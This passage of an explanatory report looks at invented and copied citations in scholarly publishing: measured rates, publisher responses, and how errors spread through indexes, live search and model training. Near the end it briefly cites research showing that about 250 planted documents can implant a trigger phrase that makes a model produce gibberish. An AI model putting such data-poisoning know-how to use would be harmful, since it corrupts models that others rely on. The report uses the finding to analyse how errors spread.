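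Searching for a reference is also becoming a less reliable way to confirm that it exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for works that seem not to exist. A person or research agent that searches for an invented title may therefore find an entry for it. A safer check is to find the paper itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site.

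### Reports from governments and international bodies

Official reports have the same problem, but no index covers their references, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In late 2025, Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about Trump administration officials playing down fake citations in a high-profile American report on children's health.

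Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government reports, legal filings and company documents than in science, where indexes and peer review make checking easier. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### How much a small share matters

The view that invented references are still a tiny problem has good support. Even at Zhao and colleagues' higher rate, about one reference in 370 in PubMed Central is invented. Misquotation is about 60 times as common, at 16.9% in Baethge and Jergas's review. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg" and that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the bigger problem. Most affected papers have only one or two invented references, often where nothing important depends on them.

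Some cases are much worse than the averages. On SSRN, one in 52 references is invented, and papers have about 64 references on average, so a reader there could meet one fairly often. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. Review articles, which doctors and research agents both use as summaries of the evidence, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

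Growth is the stronger reason for concern. If the biomedical rate was still about 4 per 10,000 papers in mid-2024, it doubled roughly every five months until early 2026. Growth may be slowing, since the last recorded increase, from 51.3 to 56.9 per 10,000, was only 11%, but seven weeks of data is too little to be sure. Papers published in early 2026 also reflect the models and habits of 2025. Newer models invent fewer references, so the rate could fall even if more authors use AI.

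A fall in the rate of invented references wouldn't remove those already in print. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many publishers probably didn't know about the problem, so the figure doesn't show that they refused to act. To get an invented reference corrected, someone has to notice it, report it and persuade a journal to respond, while a new one can enter the record whenever an author fails to check a reference list. Misattribution is the greater risk for someone deciding whether to trust a single citation, but invented references deserve attention now from those who maintain the record, because they are much easier to screen out before publication than to find afterwards.

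### What journals, conferences and preprint servers now do

arXiv has the strictest widely reported rule. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. This includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model to its user, according to 404 Media. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the ban, authors must have their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers, according to CERN Courier (2026).

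Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The results from computing education suggest that enforcement is also difficult because a reference that nobody can find may be a database error or an honest mistake. The "incontrovertible" standard is therefore sensible, though it will let many invented references through.

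Conferences and journals have a range of policies, most of which Naddaf and Quill describe:

- ICLR, a major AI conference, had a company screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 for checking by hand, in around 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but won't say how many there were.
- Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references.
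- Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect its conclusions.
- Wiley may ask authors to explain minor problems.
- IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's software.
- The *Review of International Political Economy* bars authors from resubmitting a paper in which it finds an invented reference.
- The ACM, the main professional society for computing, may retract a published paper over integrity problems caused by AI, according to Denny and colleagues.

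There is less agreement about how to handle papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions and correct it if they are incidental. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health takes a similar view. He and Hosseini argue that an invented reference in a review can amount to fabricated data, because the cited studies are the review's evidence.

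Topaz's approach fits the evidence better. In January 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a dental paper that cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. The journal corrected the reference in March, and a co-author said the error, which came from a model's suggestion, hadn't affected the conclusions. Retracting that paper would have removed its findings over one bad reference. But an invented reference is a good reason to check the rest of the list, because an author who didn't open one source may not have opened the others.

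## Whether citation errors reach the training data of later models

Some published errors reach later models, but no known study has traced an invented reference from one model's answer into a published paper, then into a training corpus and out of a newer model. Researchers have seen citation errors spread from paper to paper, enter search indexes and appear in chatbots' answers. There is less evidence that models learn such errors in training, and most of it comes from one nonsense phrase.

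### Three routes back to the reader

Suppose an agent writes in a report that smart thermostats cut household energy bills by 8%, and cites a paper that doesn't exist. A consultancy puts the report on its website, and a researcher copies the claim and the reference into a journal article.

Training is the slowest way for a citation error in a report to reach a later model. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, saves the report. A developer includes it in a training corpus, and a new model learns the miscited claim and repeats it from memory. The developer can remove the page before training or test the model for the error afterwards.

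Citations to the invented paper can also spread through a scholarly index. Google Scholar creates an entry for the paper from the article's reference list, and another author may find the entry and copy the reference. The journal could have prevented this by checking the references, and the index could prevent it by listing only papers it has located.

Citation errors spread fastest through live search, which requires no training. The next agent to research thermostats finds the consultancy's report and cites it, perhaps within days. The search engine could prevent this by leaving the report out of its results, or the agent could trace the claim to the trial and see that the trial measured only gas.

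| Link | Evidence | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors copy faulty references from other papers | Observed since before chatbots | Opening the source |
| Indexes list papers that don't exist, and authors cite them | Observed | Listing only papers that the index has located |
| Chatbots repeat a false claim soon after it goes online | Observed, probably through live search | Tracing the claim to its origin |
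| A model learns an error from its training text | Strong indirect evidence for one phrase | Filtering the corpus |
| A later model learns a reference that an earlier one invented | Inferred | Checking references before training |
| The later model's answer puts that reference into new papers | Inferred | Looking up each reference before publication |

### How people spread errors by copying

People were copying faulty references long before chatbots existed. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They found 196 misprints, but only 45 different ones, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

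They used these counts to estimate what share of citing authors had consulted the paper. Of the 196 misprints, 151 repeated an earlier one, so authors had copied each of the 45 original misprints 3.4 times on average. If authors copy correct references equally often, there are 3.4 copies for every reference taken from the paper itself, which means 1/(1 + 3.4), or 23%, of authors went to the source. More careful calculations gave 17% to 22%, and they settled on about 20%. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) extended the method to twelve famous papers. Their main calculation gave estimates from 11% to 58%, and they concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists.

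The 2002 paper miscounts the possible misprints, though this doesn't change the result. It says that there are 10,000 ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number, so two authors would almost never make the same mistake by chance. There are only 36, because each of the four digits has nine wrong alternatives. But if 196 misprints were spread evenly over 36 possibilities, each would appear about five times, not 78.

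The inference from copying a reference to not reading the paper is weaker, because an author can read a paper and still copy the reference from someone else's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they can't rigorously rule this out. They also count anyone who took the details from a trusted source as a "reader", so their 20% isn't an estimate of the share of authors who read the paper from start to finish.

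Claims can spread in the same way even when every reference is real. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines the belief that muscle fibres in the disease inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations between 242 papers that discussed the relevant molecules.

Ten of the papers had experimental data on the question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

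Review articles then made the belief look better supported than it was. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to the evidence, and found that 63% ran through a single review. Some papers also misreported their sources. A laboratory had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited this as proof that the deposits came first. Another study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, yet three papers cited it as confirmation of the belief.

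Greenberg works on this disease. His study covers only one belief, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The 94% figure is better evidence of bias than the total of 220,553 supportive citation paths, because one new citation can create thousands of paths. A model trained on these papers would encounter the belief far more often than the evidence against it, and a program that checked whether the references exist would find nothing wrong.

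Wikipedia has made such circular citations easier to start. In 2008, an American student added an invented nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited a newspaper as evidence for it, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014. A reader who counted sources would have found several, all copied from one edit. Wikipedia keeps dated versions of every article, so an agent could have checked whether anyone used the name before the student did.

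### Invented papers in scholarly indexes

The evidence is clearest for the index route. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on attacking chatbots, supposedly presented at the ACL conference in 2024. No such paper exists, but at least two real papers cite it. They also found a faulty database entry for an OpenAI paper and traced a wrong identifier for that paper into hundreds of later citations.

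*GhostCite* reports similar copying. The wrong title for AugMix, which it found in 16 conference papers, has 220 citations on Google Scholar. The paper also surveyed researchers about how they cite. Google Scholar's "Cite" button was the usual source of references for 72.6%, while 4.8% copied them from other papers. Of the 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted pasting in references without checking them. The survey is small and covers only people who chose to answer, but it suggests that one bad entry could reach many authors.

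This also changes how to interpret a repeated misprint. In 2002, the most likely explanation was that one author had copied from another. Today, twenty authors might each read the paper, export its citation from the same index and get the same error. We could infer from the error that they trusted the index, but not that they hadn't read the paper.

Each new citation makes an invented paper look more genuine, and a few copies are enough for it to pass the title check that Zhao and colleagues used. Research agents could spread such papers further because, as Sakai and colleagues warn, some now fetch references from these databases automatically.

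Indexes could break this cycle by marking entries known only from other papers' reference lists and removing the citation button from them. Some real books and old reports would also lose the button, so authors would have to type those references by hand. That extra work seems worthwhile to avoid supplying ready-made references to papers that nobody has located.

### The invented disease

Bixonimania is the best example of a false claim that reached chatbots. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the eye condition to see whether AI systems would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition",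 and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

The preprints on bixonimania, an invented disease, were obviously fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the "Galactic Triad", and the text said the whole paper was made up. A peer-reviewed journal still published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this made models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she gives no measurements.

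She presents the experiment as a demonstration of how training works, beginning with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. But the dates suggest live search, because only a few months passed between the first posts and the chatbots' answers, which is little time to collect the pages, train a model and release it. In the same interview, she mentions that chatbots also take information from the internet in real time. The experiment doesn't show whether the answers came from training or live search.

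A better test would be to ask each model about the disease with search switched off, and to include an older model, trained before the first post, as a control. If only the newer model recognized the name, it would probably have learned it in training.

Citation errors that spread through search results are worrying even if they never enter training data. On the invented web described earlier, one false article at the top of the results sharply cut GPT-5's accuracy. An agent's own report, if it contained errors, could mislead the next agent in the same way. Labelling published AI reports would help, but tracing each claim to its origin would also protect agents against false pages written by people.

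### A nonsense phrase that models learned

The strongest evidence for the training route is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. Scanning software read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

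Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

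This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training text, because the model couldn't search the web. The claim that the phrase came from Common Crawl is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the full contents of its training data. The test gave the models the surrounding text, which made the garbled phrase easier to reproduce. The test doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase when helping someone write a new paper. The results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

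It is also unclear whether models put the phrase into later papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it, and its use had grown since 2020. One possible explanation, given in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, is that a model produced the phrase and a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the text. But translation errors and ordinary plagiarism could produce the same pattern without AI. In one case, the publisher MDPI corrected "vegetative" to "scanning", which fits the translation explanation.

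Publishers were slow to remove the phrase. Elsevier at first defended it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction, but a crawler that visited before then would have saved the phrase.

Invented references may be harder for models to learn than the microscopy phrase, since the only papers GPT-4.1 recalled almost word for word were heavily cited. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the title and authors of an invented paper that was cited only once. It is more likely to repeat an error with hundreds of copies, such as the one in the AugMix title. But the microscopy phrase appeared in very few papers before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so a few copies can be enough if the prompt closely matches the original text.

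### Why this is different from model collapse

Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which later models learn today's invented references. In support, they cite research on model collapse, a general loss of quality in models trained on other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text produced by the one before. The models got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first.

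Chance alone can remove rare content from training data. Suppose each text a model generates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a rare disease, and the model generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn about the disease, and neither can the models trained on its output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models' errors levelled off.

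A simple example shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample, then produces the next sample around its estimate. Each sample adds a random error with variance *v*. If every sample replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after ten generations is 10*v*. If every sample joins the earlier ones, the second is only half of the data, the third only a third, and so on. The variance is then:

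*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)

This comes to 1.55*v* after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65*v*.

The reply doesn't fully settle the matter. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that even a small fixed share of machine-generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But both sides address a model's overall quality, which is weak evidence of whether it repeats a particular false citation.

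The spread of a false citation differs from model collapse, in which rare content disappears, because it makes a rare error common. Keeping the old data protects against collapse but not against false citations, because the old data may already contain the error. A model could be excellent overall and still give the wrong title for the AugMix paper.

The number of copies of an error may also matter more than their share of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the model was small or over twenty times larger and trained on far more text. A false claim may need more copies, because other documents usually contradict it, and none contradicted the planted behaviour.

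### How far errors could build up

A simple model shows how copied errors could accumulate. Suppose machines write a share *s* of each round of new text and people write the rest. People make errors at a rate *h*. Machines copy a share *c* of the existing errors, *e*, and add new ones at a rate *n*. The error share in the next round is:

(1 − *s*)*h* + *s*(*ce* + *n*)

Suppose that machines write half of the text, that people make citation errors at a rate of 1%, and that machines copy every existing error and add new ones at a rate of 5%. If the error share starts at 1%, it rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × (1% + 5%) = 3.5% in the next round, then to about 4.8%, 5.4% and 5.7%, and eventually settles at 6%. If machines copy only half of the existing errors, it settles at 4%.

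The general formula for the level at which it settles is:

((1 − *s*)*h* + *sn*) / (1 − *sc*)

| Share written by machines | No errors copied | Half copied | All copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 46.0% |

Copying errors makes little difference while people write most of the text, but a large difference when machines do. If machines write 50% of the text and all errors are copied, halving the rate of new errors lowers the final error level from 6% to 3.5%, which is slightly better than halving the copying. If machines write 90%, halving the rate of new errors still leaves the level at 23.5%, while halving the copying brings it to 8.4%.

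Keeping the old text slows the build-up of errors but doesn't lower their eventual share. If each round's text is added to the earlier text instead of replacing it, the error share after four rounds is 3.5% rather than 5.7%, but it still moves towards 6%. This is another reason why the reply to model collapse gives little reassurance about copied errors.

These numbers are illustrative. No study has measured *c* for citations, and the model treats every error as equally easy to copy. It also assumes that people never copy errors, which Simkin and Roychowdhury's results contradict. If people also copied half of the existing errors, on top of their own 1%, the 6% would become 12%. Corrections and better models would lower that figure.

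### Filtering the training text

Developers can't delete every page that contains a known error without also losing pages that correct it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove their own article explaining that the phrase is nonsense. A filter for "bixonimania" would likewise remove the many web pages that now mention the disease only to say that it is fake. A model trained without those pages would be less able to warn users that the disease is fake.

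Another common filter removes duplicate pages. It would reduce the effect of repetition by catching ten reprints of one article, but it would miss ten different papers that contain the same invented reference, because the rest of their text differs.

A more promising filter would look up the references in each paper before training and remove those that match nothing. Many of the removed references would be real, as the hand checks of published papers showed. That is a serious problem for a journal, which might punish an author, but much less so for a developer, who would only lose a line of text. The filter would have to look for the cited paper itself, because an index entry is no longer enough to show that the paper exists. It would also miss real papers cited for claims they don't support, an error much more common than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

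Provenance records would help with errors that are discovered later. For each document, a developer could store the web address, the publisher, the date of collection and the version. If a journal then retracted or corrected a paper, the developer could find every copy and leave it out of the next model's training. Someone investigating a strange phrase could also look up where it came from, instead of inferring it from which models repeat it.

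Such records show where a document came from but not whether it is true, and a report that an agent wrote may carry a person's name. The archives are also too large to check by hand. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl held more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) in early 2024. Even so, the archive covers only a small part of the web, so many published errors will never enter it.

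A developer could supply the missing evidence by testing directly whether a model reproduces invented references from its training data. It could add harmless invented references to a training corpus, some once, some ten times and some a hundred times, and train a small model on it. A second model, trained on the same corpus without them, would serve as a control. If only the first model produced those references with search switched off, the test would show that this can happen and roughly how many copies it takes.
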